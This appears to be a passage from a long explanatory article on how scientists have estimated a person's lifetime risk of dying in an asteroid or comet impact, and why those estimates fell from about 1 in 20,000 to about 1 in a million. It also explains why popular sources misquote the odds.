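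Morrison and colleagues gave a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the lifetime odds. The range reflects only their uncertainty about how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Impacts above the lowest threshold they considered happen about once in 100,000 years, and those above the highest once in several million.

At the lowest threshold, 1.5 billion deaths every 100,000 years would average 15,000 a year, a risk of 1 in 4,900 over 75 years. At the other end of the range, the same number of deaths every 3.5 million years would average about 430 a year. Adding 300 tsunami deaths a year makes the lifetime risk 1 in 100,000.

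Both calculations assume 1.5 billion deaths per impact. If an impact at their central threshold instead killed 10% of the world's population, as Harris later assumed for the smallest global catastrophes, the total would be 1,400 deaths a year and the lifetime odds would be 1 in 52,000.

The range also leaves out uncertainty in the impact rate, which Morrison and colleagues thought they knew to within a factor of two. Doubling the rate at the lowest threshold would give odds of about 1 in 2,400. Morrison and colleagues also mention that Chapman and Morrison's more cautious paper in *Nature* allowed for a threshold as low as 20,000 megatons instead of 50,000. A range that included all these uncertainties would be considerably wider than 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

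### What the estimate left out

The estimate is a background risk, meaning that it is not reduced to account for asteroids that astronomers had already found to be harmless. Such a reduction would have been small at the time, because by the end of 1992 astronomers had cataloged 163 asteroids that cross Earth's orbit and had found fewer than 10% of those around 1 kilometer across. But they knew that none of the asteroids crossing Earth's orbit was large enough to repeat the dinosaur extinction, so the 50 deaths a year from impacts of that size could come only from comets.

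Morrison and colleagues discussed the danger that a country might mistake an airburst for a nuclear attack and start a war, but included no deaths from this in their total. They also did not add a separate estimate for the political and economic collapse that might follow a famine. They did not work out how many lives tsunami warnings would save, which would have lowered the total.

The calculation also counts only people alive at the time of the impact, so human extinction counts as about 5 billion deaths, even though it would prevent all future generations from being born. Morrison and colleagues called extinction the most extreme problem their analysis raised, and put its annual probability below 1 in 100 million.

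### The comparison with air crashes

The figure became famous because an American's lifetime chance of dying in a plane crash was also about 1 in 20,000. *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball's 1994 article in the British newspaper The Independent, opened with this comparison. Chapman and Morrison had published a table in *Nature* that listed the odds of dying from various causes in the United States. The Planetary Society later reprinted the table but changed the odds for asteroids to 1 in 40,000. The other odds include 1 in 100 for car accidents, 1 in 5,000 for electrocution, 1 in 30,000 for floods and 1 in 1 million for fireworks accidents.

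Journalists had compared asteroids with air crashes before 1994. Willett repeated a calculation from the magazine *Discover* in a 1992 column, *Lucifer's Hammer*. About 130 Americans, out of a population of 250 million, died in airline disasters each year, which gives odds of roughly 1 in 40,000 over 50 years. The asteroid odds of 1 in 6,000 made an impact seem about six times as dangerous. Over 75 years, the same airline deaths give odds of 1 in 26,000, fairly close to the number in *Nature*. These odds are for an American who flies an average amount, and someone who never flies faces almost none of this risk.

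The Spaceguard committee had deliberately left the comparison out of its 1992 report. An Inclusive Litany (1993) reproduces part of a Boston Globe Magazine article in which Richard Binzel, a committee member, explained why. He said the numbers were correct but might mislead the public, because people die in plane crashes every year and no meteorite is known to have killed anyone.

The same article wrongly gives the chance of a global catastrophe in one person's lifetime as 1 in 70,000, and calls this comparable to the risk of dying in a plane crash. At two impacts per million years, the chance of a catastrophe over 70 years is about 1 in 7,000. If a catastrophe kills a quarter of humanity, a person's chance of dying in one is about 1 in 29,000.

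Chapman and Morrison avoided this mistake by comparing the chance of dying in an impact with the chance of dying from other causes, as Nugent and colleagues point out. But they compared a world average for asteroids with American odds for air crashes and other accidents. In a ranking of 17 causes of death worldwide, Morrison and colleagues put global impact catastrophes 12th, just below a group of rare accidents that includes airliner crashes.

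The choice of country matters even more for natural disasters, which kill far more people in poor countries than in rich ones. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, natural disasters had killed about 6 million people worldwide in the 20th century, or roughly 65,000 a year, about 20 times the 3,300 annual deaths expected from impacts. But Chapman estimated that, among events that kill more than 100 million people at once, impacts cause more expected deaths than all other natural disasters combined.

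Morrison and colleagues wrote that an average American was more likely to die from an impact than from a flood, an earthquake or a severe storm. Floods killed an average of 142 Americans a year between 1966 and 1989, and the American share of 3,300 impact deaths a year would be about 150. The uncertainty in the impact estimate is far larger than this difference, so floods could easily be the greater risk.

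## Why did the expert estimate fall to about 1 in a million?

Between 1994 and 2010, the estimated toll from impacts fell from about 3,300 deaths a year to 91, and the estimated lifetime risk fell from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in a million. The main reason is that astronomers found most of the large asteroids near Earth and calculated that none of them will hit in the next century. Researchers also revised their estimates of how many asteroids exist and how many people an impact would kill. In 2017, NASA estimated a somewhat higher risk, about 1 in 500,000.

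### Background risk and residual risk

The 1994 estimate is a background risk, meaning it is calculated as if no asteroid's path were known. Gravity determines an asteroid's path almost completely, so, as the National Research Council points out, the true chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth in a given period is either 1 or 0. Scientists use probabilities because they don't know the paths of the asteroids they haven't found.

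Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can usually calculate its path for about the next century. If it will miss Earth, they remove it from the risk calculation. The risk from everything else is called the residual risk. Finding an asteroid can therefore lower the assessed risk without changing the asteroid's path. The Council compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which doesn't affect the traffic but shows whether it is safe to cross.

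To calculate the residual risk, researchers multiply the expected deaths from each size class by the share of its asteroids that nobody has found:

residual deaths per year = r₁d₁(1 − c₁) + r₂d₂(1 − c₂) + …

Here r is the impact rate and d is the average number of deaths per impact, as in the background calculation. The survey completeness, c, is the share of the estimated number of asteroids that astronomers have discovered. If one class of asteroids causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, finding 90% of them leaves 100 expected deaths a year from the undiscovered ones, and finding 95% leaves 50.

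The formula assumes that all the discovered asteroids will miss, which was very likely but not certain before the search began. About 940 asteroids are over 1 kilometer across, and each has about a 1.5 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year. So the chance that at least one of them was on course to hit within a century was about 1 in 7,000. If astronomers had found such an asteroid, the assessed risk would have risen enormously.

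Some known asteroids still pose a small risk. Almost 2,000 have some chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years, according to the European Space Agency's article *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*. Most are very small, and their chances of impact are typically far below 1%.

### The estimates from 1994 to 2012

The table lists the estimates through 2012. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, reported the last two figures from a talk by Alan Harris. His calculations also produced the Council's 91 deaths a year. The odds are calculated for an 80-year life and the approximate world population at the time of each estimate.

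| Estimate | Type of risk | Expected deaths per year | Odds over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 book chapter | Background | 3,300 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 2003 NASA study | Background | 1,300 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 2004 forecast for 2008 | Residual | 155 | 1 in 510,000 |
| 2010 Council report | Residual | 91 | 1 in 930,000 |
| 2012 talk | Residual | 64 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2012 forecast for 2030 | Residual | 33 | 1 in 2.7 million |

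The Council's figure gives the odds of about 1 in a million. Harris calculated it in 2009, when the world had about 6.8 billion people:

91 × 80 / 6.8 billion = 1 in 930,000

### From 3,300 to 1,300 deaths a year

Chapman attributes the drop between the 1994 and 2003 estimates to lower estimates of the number of asteroids over 1 kilometer and higher estimates of the size needed for global effects. Both changes make global catastrophes rarer. The 1994 calculation has one every 500,000 years, while Harris's simplified calculation has one every 2 million years. At 1.5 billion deaths each, that change alone would reduce the average from 3,000 deaths a year to 750. Removing known asteroids does not explain the drop, because both estimates are background risks.

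In *Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks*, Harris converted the result of the 2003 study, which he co-wrote, into lifetime odds of about 1 in 60,000. By then, astronomers had ruled out about half of the risk by finding asteroids that will miss, so he put the odds for people then alive at about 1 in 100,000. (Halving the risk exactly gives 1 in 115,000.) He warned that both figures could be wrong by a factor of several, mainly because the effects of an impact are uncertain.

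Chapman's version of the 2003 estimate has a central value of 1,090 deaths a year and a range of 363 to 3,209, which corresponds to lifetime odds of 1 in 217,000 to 1 in 25,000. The 1994 estimate of 3,300 deaths a year is just above this range.

### From 1,300 to 155

In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of the asteroids over 1 kilometer within ten years. This search, called the Spaceguard Survey, had found about 55% of them by early 2004. Chapman used the 2003 study to forecast a remaining risk of 155 deaths a year once the survey reached its goal. Impacts on land account for 51 of these deaths, tsunamis for 16 and global effects for 88.

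The 2003 study forecast a residual risk of about 300 deaths a year. Chapman's figure is lower because he assumed that only a tenth of the people in a flooded area would die. Without that assumption, his estimate of tsunami deaths would rise from 16 to 160 a year, and his total from 155 to 299. The same assumption probably explains most of the difference between the study's background total of 1,300 and Chapman's 1,090.

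Chapman's two totals use the same assumptions about impact rates and deaths, so the difference between them shows the effect of discoveries alone. Completing the survey would reduce expected deaths from 1,090 to 155 a year, a factor of seven. The share caused by impacts too small for global effects would rise from less than 10% of the background risk to 43% of the residual risk, because the survey finds large asteroids much more easily than small ones.

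Chapman gave a range of 36 to 813 deaths a year for the residual risk, or lifetime odds of 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 97,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from global effects, estimated at 3 to 695 deaths a year. The later figures of 91 and 64 are both within the full range, and the apparent fall from 155 to 64 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the calculation.

### From 155 to 91

By 2010, astronomers had found about 85% of the asteroids over 1 kilometer, slightly less than the 90% Chapman had forecast. Yet the residual risk was lower than he had predicted, so the difference must come mostly from revised estimates.

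The National Research Council describes three revisions by Harris. First, he accounted for a dip in the number of medium-sized asteroids, which the 2003 study had not done. He also lowered the number of tsunami deaths, partly because the study had used different death tolls in separate parts of its calculation. Finally, he raised the estimate for airbursts by assuming they destroy a larger area and by counting smaller objects.

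*NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* (Morrison, 2008) reproduced a commentary that Harris wrote for *Nature* about the effect of the dip. Harris wrote that about two-thirds of the risk from medium-sized asteroids had disappeared "without even looking at the sky". His new estimate of the number of asteroids cut the forecast of residual deaths from 300 a year to about 80. That is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1.1 million, which Harris compared to the risk of dying in a fireworks accident.

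Harris's odds of 1 in 700,000, which Plait reported in a column the same year, imply a slightly higher toll of about 120 deaths a year, assuming 6.8 billion people and an 80-year life. That is between Chapman's forecast and the Council's figure. Harris's odds therefore fell from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 700,000 mainly because he switched from background risk to residual risk. Removing half of the background risk had given him 1 in 100,000, and further discoveries and the revised counts account for the rest of the drop.

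About half of the Council's 91 deaths a year come from undiscovered asteroids over 1 kilometer, and the other half from smaller ones. Although 15% of the large asteroids remained undiscovered, they carried less than 15% of the original risk, which would have been more than 100 deaths a year. The largest asteroids are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find, so astronomers had discovered a greater share of them. Only about 30 remained undiscovered above Harris's 1.5-kilometer threshold for global effects. If each has a 1.5 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a year and would kill an average of a billion people, together they cause 45 expected deaths a year.

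### From 91 to 64 and 33

NASA estimated in September 2011 that astronomers had found 911 of the 981 asteroids over 1 kilometer, or 93%, so the undiscovered share had fallen from 15% to 7%. Reducing the 45 expected deaths from large asteroids in the same proportion leaves 21. Adding about 46 from smaller asteroids gives 67, close to the 64 in Harris's talk, so discoveries alone could explain this change.

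Astronomers could not reach the forecast of 33 expected deaths a year for 2030 without finding many smaller asteroids as well. Even if they discovered every remaining asteroid over 1 kilometer and none of them were going to hit Earth, smaller ones would still account for more than 40 expected deaths a year.

From 1994 to 2010, expected deaths fell by a factor of 36. Asteroid discoveries account for a factor of about seven, by Chapman's figures, and revised assumptions for a factor of about five. The reduction from discoveries is more secure because it depends on the calculated paths of real asteroids. Researchers could still reverse some of the revisions, especially those about tsunami deaths and the threshold for global effects.

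One revision since 2010 would raise the estimate. Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015), in *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, estimated that an impact like Tunguska happens about every 500 years, compared with every 2,000 years in the Council's report, and concluded that airbursts are more dangerous than scientists had thought. The effect on the total is modest, however, because an average of 5,000 deaths every 500 years would be 10 deaths a year.

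### NASA's 2017 estimate

A newer total from NASA is higher than the Council's. In slides from May 2017, NASA put the background risk at 2,500 casualties a year and the risk from objects that would still be undiscovered in 2023 at 180 a year (NASA 2017). For the 2017 population of about 7.5 billion, these rates correspond to lifetime odds of 1 in 38,000 and 1 in 520,000.

The residual risk in these slides is about twice the Council's, even though astronomers had found many more asteroids in the meantime. The increase comes from the model of impact effects. The background risk is also about twice that of the 2003 study, and undiscovered objects account for only 7% of it, roughly the same share as in 2010.

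NASA had reworked the 2003 model of global effects so that the harm depends on an impact's energy instead of the asteroid's diameter. For each energy, the new model uses a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for the share of the world population affected. If the highest value is much further from the most likely one than the lowest is, the average will be higher than the most likely value, which could explain part of the increase. Some of the increase may also come from including survivors in "casualties", because NASA's impact models from that period counted everyone in the damaged area as affected.

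NASA's *2017 Report of the NEO Science Definition Team* updated the 2003 study with a new team of experts. In its summary, NASA estimated that there are about 25,000 asteroids over 140 meters, and that finding 90% of them would eliminate 99% of the risk from undetected asteroids. If the 99% refers to the background risk of 2,500 casualties a year, about 25 a year would remain, or lifetime odds of 1 in 3.8 million.

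Several later studies improved parts of the calculation without calculating a new total risk. Nugent and colleagues recalculated the impact rate for asteroids larger than 140 meters, Dai and Timmermann simulated the effects of dust on crops, and Wheeler and colleagues refined the model of local damage.

### How much of the search remains?

Astronomers now know of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), a paper on telescope design. They have found about 95% of those over 1 kilometer, 40% of those between 140 meters and 1 kilometer, and 10% of those between 45 and 140 meters.

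Other recent figures are similar. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids over 1 kilometer, with about 50 left to find, which also means 95% have been found. It lists 11,373 over 140 meters, with about 14,000 left, which means 45% have been found. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, put the share found in this larger group at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026).

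Small differences in completeness, the share of asteroids already found, can change the residual risk substantially. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that astronomers had found only 88% of the asteroids over 1 kilometer. That would leave 12% undiscovered instead of 5%, making the residual risk from large asteroids more than twice as high. Completeness estimates differ mostly because they assume different total numbers of asteroids. In 2008, for example, Harris calculated a completeness of 79% from 742 discoveries, while Lindley Johnson, a NASA official, calculated 86% from 744.

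Most of the remaining work is on smaller asteroids. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of those over 140 meters by 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. When it announced the results of the 2017 study, it was finding about 500 a year. Based on its 2025 figures, NASA would need to find another 11,500 to reach 90%, which would take 23 years at 500 a year.

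The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, one of two new telescopes that should speed up the search, is designed to photograph the sky repeatedly for ten years. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulated this survey and found that the observatory would discover about 127,000 NEOs, nearly eight times as many as the most productive survey had found by November 2024. It would detect 72% of NEOs over 140 meters, so it would not reach the 90% goal by itself.

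NASA's Near-Earth Object Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, will be better at finding dark asteroids, which are hard to see with ordinary telescopes. In February 2026, thetimes.gr reported that NASA planned to launch it in 2027.

Experts disagree about how much this search is worth. According to the 2003 study, removing 90% of the residual risk from smaller asteroids would cost $236 million to $397 million. Harris argued in 2008 that 80 deaths a year was already negligible compared with other risks, and that the cost rises steeply for smaller asteroids. He thought the surveys' scientific value was a better reason to continue them. Chapman expected many people to consider the money well spent, because they tend to fear sudden, deadly disasters outside their control more than ordinary dangers that kill more people.

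### How 2024 YR4 briefly raised the risk

A new discovery can also raise the assessed risk for a time. In late 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimated chance passed 1% on January 27, 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The estimate later peaked at more than 3% (Parolari, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, 2026).

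The chance of an impact often rises like this before it falls to zero. At first, astronomers can only say that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide region. Suppose that region is a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. More observations might shorten the line to 33 Earth widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, even though the asteroid is going to miss. When further observations shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

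By a rough calculation, 2024 YR4 added about 1 in 45 million to an average person's risk of dying in an asteroid impact. The asteroid is about 61 meters across, and by Morrison and colleagues' rule, one of that size kills an average of about 6,000 people when it hits a random place on Earth. A 3% chance of an impact therefore adds about 180 expected deaths. This is about twice the Council's figure of 91 deaths a year, but only about 2.5% of the 7,280 deaths expected over 80 years at that rate. The added risk was much higher for people who lived near the possible impact sites.

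Further observations in 2025 ruled out a significant risk to Earth but left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. The asteroid had become too faint for every telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it again on February 18 and 26, 2026. From these observations, NASA (2026) calculated that it will pass 21,200 kilometers from the Moon in 2032. NASA attributed the new result to more precise measurements, not to any change in the asteroid's orbit. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the asteroid cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

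Such alarms may become more common as new surveys find more objects. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) describes a test with an imaginary 10-meter asteroid on the same path. The Webb telescope could have ruled out an impact on Earth before the asteroid became too faint to see, but telescopes on the ground could not. Without Webb, the assessed risk might have stayed higher for years, until the asteroid returned.

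### Why comets are a growing share of the risk

As surveys remove asteroids from the calculation, the small risk from long-period comets becomes a larger share of the remaining risk. If comets cause 1% of the 1,300 deaths a year estimated in the 2003 study, they cause 13 deaths a year. That is 8% of Chapman's residual estimate, 14% of the Council's and 39% of Harris's forecast for 2030.

Comets may already account for almost all of the remaining risk from the largest impacts. Harris and colleagues explain that astronomers have probably found every near-Earth asteroid over about 4 kilometers, and that none will hit Earth in the next century. According to the 2003 study, it is also possible, and perhaps likely, that long-period comets cause most impacts large enough for a mass extinction, because the number of asteroids drops steeply above 2 kilometers.

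Astronomers usually discover these comets only about two years before the comets' closest approach to the Sun. In January 2013, they found Comet Siding Spring, which at first seemed to have a small chance of hitting Mars in October 2014. It missed, but it would have hit at 56 kilometers per second. At that speed, each ton carries nearly eight times as much energy as it would at 20 kilometers per second. A warning of less than two years would be too short to deflect such an object.

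### Which figure should people quote?

The background risk is better for questions about the long run. Astronomers can predict most asteroids' paths for only about a century, so today's discoveries are little help in estimating the risk to someone born in 2200. The asteroids near Earth are also gradually replaced. Chapman notes that they typically last a few million years before they fall into the Sun, hit a planet or leave the solar system, while new ones arrive from the asteroid belt. The background risk is also the right starting point for judging what a survey achieves, because the residual risk already includes the benefit of past surveys.

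For people now alive, the residual risk is more accurate. A 5-kilometer asteroid that will miss Earth for the next hundred years cannot kill anyone in an ordinary lifetime from today, so including it overstates the risk. Quoting 1 in 20,000 as a living person's risk ignores the results of decades of searching.

The residual risk is the better choice for a person's lifetime odds, as long as the writer gives the date and the range of uncertainty. It changes with every survey and depends on an estimate of how many asteroids remain undiscovered, which makes it harder to compare over time, but the background risk depends on the same estimates of population and damage. The Council's figure of about 1 in a million describes what astronomers knew around 2010, while NASA's figure of about 1 in 500,000 uses a newer model and the discoveries it expected by 2023.

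## Why do popular explainers give such different odds?

Most of the odds quoted in the press and online come from a few scientific estimates, usually by Harris or by Chapman and Morrison. The quoted odds differ because some writers left out the time period, some applied the odds to a different event, and some kept using estimates that newer asteroid surveys had made outdated.

### The origin of 1 in 75 million

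On February 14, 2013, The Economist published a chart comparing the odds of dying from various causes. The accompanying text, copied in the blog post *Danger of death!* (2013), describes these as the odds of dying "in any given year". Prudent Investor Newsletters' *Chart of the Day* (2013) gives the chart's figure for asteroids as 1 in 74,817,414.

This figure almost certainly comes from the National Research Council's estimate of 91 deaths a year. The World (2013), a news site, listed the National Academies, the Council's parent body, among The Economist's sources. Multiplying the odds by 91 gives the population that The Economist must have used:

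74,817,414 × 91 = 6.81 billion

That was roughly the world population in 2009, when Harris calculated the 91 deaths.

The other odds in the chart are for the United States. Gizmodo's *The Odds of Dying in a Freak Accident* quotes 1 in 50,729,141 for fireworks and 1 in 25,364,571 for bee stings. These would correspond to six deaths from fireworks and 12 from bee stings in a population of 304.4 million, about that of the United States in 2008. In the same population, the asteroid odds would give 4.07 deaths, which is not a whole number, so they must have a different basis.

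The chart's figure is therefore an annual residual risk, and over 80 years it becomes 1 in 935,000. But writers soon began quoting it without saying that it was annual. Within about a week, the blogger Bilbo (2013) put the danger of being killed by an asteroid at "approximately 1 in 75,000,000" and gave no time period. Business Insider later quoted all eight digits, also without a time period. The 1 in 75 million in Hulick's 2017 article for children is very probably the same number. If those were lifetime odds, impacts would kill only about one person a year on average.

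Leaving "per year" out of annual odds can also make experts seem to disagree. In *Throwback Thursday*, a forum post about an article from the blog Starts With a Bang, a reader pointed out that Plait's column, which gives lifetime odds of 1 in 700,000, put the risk about 100 times higher than the article did. The risk over a lifetime is about 80 times the annual risk, so a difference in period could explain nearly all of the gap.

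The eight digits are also misleading because the estimate of 91 deaths a year is very uncertain. Chapman's range for a similar estimate was 36 to 813 deaths a year. Likelier's *What are the odds of dying from an asteroid or comet impact?*, a web page last reviewed in 2026, gives lifetime odds of 1 in 1,351,351. That is 1 divided by 0.00000074, a number with only two significant digits. The page's own range, from 1 in 166,667 to 1 in 10 million, covers a factor of 60.

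### Lifetime odds quoted as annual odds

The opposite mistake makes the risk look far too high. Discover's *A Fistful of Risks* gives 1 in 20,000 as the chance that an impact will kill you "next year", along with nearly everybody else on Earth. That figure is the 1994 estimate of the risk over a lifetime. If it were the annual risk, an impact would kill nearly everyone about once every 20,000 years, and our species, which is about 300,000 years old, would have been through roughly 15 such impacts.

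Stephen Nelson, a geologist at Tulane University, made the same mistake in his course notes. An online adaptation of an early version of the notes gives odds of 1 in 20,000 "in any given year". The table below it puts the odds of dying in a car accident at 1 in 100, which can only be a lifetime figure, since car accidents don't kill 1% of Americans each year.

Nelson's later version, *Meteorites, Impacts, and Mass Extinction*, replaces the single number with a range of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250,000, again for any given year. These are almost certainly lifetime odds too, and they probably come from Chapman and Morrison's paper in *Nature*, which allowed for a global catastrophe threshold as low as 20,000 megatons. By the companion chapter's figures, impacts above that energy happen about once in 58,000 years. If each one killed 1.5 billion of the 5.5 billion people then alive, the risk over 75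 years would be 1 in 2,800, which rounds to 1 in 3,000.

The other end of the range, 1 in 250,000, appears on its own in *Odds of Death by Asteroid?* (2013), a news article from the day of the Chelyabinsk explosion. The article gives it as the chance of "getting killed by a meteorite", with no period and no source. If the figure does come from the 1994 range, it is the lowest risk that Chapman and Morrison considered, and their central estimate was more than ten times as high.

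SparkCalc's *Meteorite Strike Chance Calculator* uses 1 in 250,000 as the lifetime chance of being hit by a meteorite, which is much less likely than dying in a large impact. With 8.2 billion people, that figure would mean about 400 people hit every year, but confirmed cases are so rare that Ann Hodges is still famous for being struck in her Alabama home in 1954. Discover's figure for a direct hit, 1 in 150 trillion a year, is too low, because with 6 billion people it would mean one person hit every 25,000 years.

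### The origin of 1 in 156,000

The study behind the 2025 headlines, by Nugent and colleagues, gives the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth during a person's lifetime, not the person's chance of dying in one. They thought the chance of an impact was worth knowing because even people far away would probably see footage of it and be affected emotionally.

The press turned this into a risk of death by adding an assumption. Briefly quotes the Mail Online story as "Assuming that an impact will kill one in 1,000 people". The calculation is then

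9.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 71 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 155,000

Here 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ is the number of impacts per year and 71 is the average lifespan in years. Rounding the impact rate to 9 × 10⁻⁵, as in one of the study's tables, gives 1 in 156,000.

With 8.1 billion people, one death in 1,000 means 8.1 million deaths per impact, or an average of about 740 a year. That is well below the 2,500 casualties a year in NASA's 2017 background estimate, but about four times the residual estimate of 180. A typical impact in this size range would kill far fewer than 8.1 million people. A 315-meter asteroid kills around 160,000 on average, so an average of 8.1 million depends on rare, much larger asteroids, most of which astronomers have already found. Nugent and colleagues noted that excluding known objects would lower the chance of an impact by 38% to 55%. Expected deaths would fall by more, because surveys have found a greater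 share of the large asteroids than of the small ones.

The odds depend entirely on the share of people an impact is assumed to kill. If it killed one person in 10,000, the odds of dying would be 1 in 1.56 million, and if it killed one in 100, they would be 1 in 15,600. On the study's chart, a long bar shows the chance that an impact kills a given person. Nugent and colleagues put the asteroid symbol at the bar's visual center only to avoid implying an average, but some readers seem to have taken its position as an estimate. ScienceAlert described flu as "similarly deadly to an asteroid impact", and in the study's data flu kills about 1 in 2,100 of the people who catch it. The press's figure of one in 1,000 may come from the same misreading.

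Later reports presented the assumption as a finding. Particle.news' *Lifetime Asteroid Death Risk Exceeds Rabies* credits the 1 in 156,000 figure to Nugent's team. Asianet News said an asteroid is more likely to kill you than lightning is, because the odds for lightning are 1 in 163,000. The lightning figure follows from the study's data, in which lightning kills about 28 of 320 million Americans each year. But the two risks differ by only 4%, and lightning would have been the greater risk if the assumed death rate had been one in 1,100 instead of one in 1,000.

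Gizmodo's *Very Important Study Calculates Your Chance of Being Killed by an Asteroid* reported that an asteroid impact is more likely to kill you than contracting rabies is. But the study's rabies figures cover the 800,000 Americans who seek treatment after an animal bite each year, about five of whom die. Most people in that group never contract rabies, which is almost always fatal once symptoms appear.

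Science News Explores' *Analyze This* accurately reported the study's finding that people are more likely to be alive during an asteroid strike than to be struck by lightning.

Confusing the chance that an asteroid hits Earth with a person's chance of being killed by one is an old mistake. Popular Science's *The Sky is Falling! The Sky is Falling!* (2002) reported a Princeton estimate of 1 in 5,000 for the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth, and compared it with the odds of an individual dying from another cause. The excerpt doesn't give a time period for the odds, but if large asteroids hit about once in 500,000 years, 1 in 5,000 is the chance of an impact in a century. If such an impact killed a quarter of humanity, a person's risk of dying from one would be 1 in 20,000 over the same century.

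When the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 2.3% chance of hitting Earth, GZERO Media compared that figure with an estimate that 96% of passengers survive plane accidents. The remaining 4% is the risk of death for passengers already in an accident, whereas the 2.3% was the chance that the asteroid would hit anywhere on Earth. Under Morrison and colleagues' rule for estimating deaths, an average person's chance of being killed by the asteroid was then about 1 in 60 million.

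### Figures that cover only some impacts

Plait's Slate column gives two different odds. The 1 in 700,000 figure is Harris's estimate for impacts of all sizes. The 1 in 1.5 million figure is Plait's own illustration and covers only impacts that kill everyone.

Gizmodo's *Why you're more likely to die from a meteor strike* mistakes Plait's example for Harris's method. It starts with the extinction risk, about 1 in 1.43 million, and doubles it to include smaller, more frequent impacts that carry the same risk, which gives roughly 1 in 700,000. This matches Harris's figure only by coincidence, because he added up deaths across the whole range of sizes. Plait's example gives no reason to stop at two kinds of impact, and adding a third with the same risk would give 1 in 480,000. Syfy's *When Will the Earth Get Hit by Another Asteroid?* (2014) repeats the 1 in 700,000 and also explains it by comparing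 the time between global impacts with a human lifespan.

The figure of 1 in 1.6 million covers only local impacts and omits the larger risk from global ones. Howard's 2016 National Geographic article, *What Are the Odds a Meteorite Could Kill You?*, gives lifetime odds of 1 in 1.6 million for a local impact and 1 in 75,000 for a global one, both taken from a 2014 paper by Nelson. Howard does not explain how Nelson calculated them, but both are consistent with the background estimates of the 2000s. With the 2014 population of about 7.2 billion, they imply 56 deaths a year from local impacts and 1,200 from global ones. The local estimate is close to the figure of about 52 deaths a year from asteroids of 50 to 300 meters given by the 2003 NASA study with Chapman's correction for tsunamis.

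Nelson's two risks add up to about 1 in 72,000, so anyone who quotes only the 1 in 1.6 million figure leaves out more than 95% of the total risk.

Discover's *The Most Important Thing You Need to Know*, written for the 2013 flyby, is clearer about its limits. Its odds of 1 in 40 million cover only Tunguska-sized impacts over the next 50 years. The article assumes that one such impact happens every 1,000 years, that a person has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being within reach of the blast, and that one in ten people within reach die.

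The Planetary Society used the same interval but got 1 in 5 million, a risk eight times as high. It assumed the blast covers an area 2.5 times smaller but kills everyone inside it, and it calculated the risk over 100 years instead of 50. These three differences account exactly for the factor of eight. Both estimates are far smaller than the risk from larger asteroids.

### Old estimates still in use

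Surveys have reduced the estimated risk so much that a figure can be ten times too high because it is old. Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* reports that astronomers had found about 75% of the asteroids over 1 kilometer, none of them a threat. It puts the average toll from the remaining 25% at 1,000 deaths a year. That is close to Harris's background figure for global impacts, which counts all the asteroids, both found and unfound. A quarter of that toll would be 250 deaths a year, and the risk from the unfound asteroids was probably lower still, since the largest asteroids are the easiest to find.

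*The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, a page from the team that runs the ATLAS survey telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa, says near the top that asteroids kill about 1,000 people a year on average. Much further down, it explains that surveys have lowered the expected toll to 100. For 7 billion people, the first number means lifetime odds of 1 in 88,000 and the second 1 in 875,000, so a reader who stops early will overestimate the risk tenfold.

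The Economist's *A close shave* (2013), published nine days after the chart, quotes the scientist John Tonry's best guess of "maybe 100 people a year". This is nearly the same estimate as the 1 in 75 million, although few readers would have noticed that.

Nelson's later notes also combine old and new information. Nelson reports that NASA had found 93% of the asteroids over 1 kilometer by September 2011, yet the odds on the same page still range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250,000. In 2016, Howard put Nelson's 1 in 75,000 next to Harris's 1 in 700,000 and called the calculations similar. The methods probably were similar, but Harris had excluded the known asteroids, and Nelson's figure is consistent with a calculation that included them.

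### Faulty comparisons

Many explainers compare asteroids with some other danger, which creates more chances for error. The clearest example, the claim that meteors kill more Americans than rifles, compared an annual risk with a lifetime one. Petzold corrected the claim but then made an error that understated the asteroid risk. After finding Harris's odds of 1 in 60,000, he multiplied the expected deaths per year from each type of impact by the chance of such an impact in an 80-year life. This cut the total from 1,290 deaths a year to 3.64 and the odds to about 1 in 20 million.

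Petzold's adjustment counts the rarity of impacts twice. If an impact kills 25,000 people once every 1,000 years, the average is 25 deaths a year, which already accounts for that rarity. Over 80 years, the expected toll is 25 × 80, or 2,000 deaths. Petzold instead multiplied the 25 by 0.08, the chance of an impact in that time, and got 2. His earlier figure of 1 in 60,000 was the correct reading of Harris's table.

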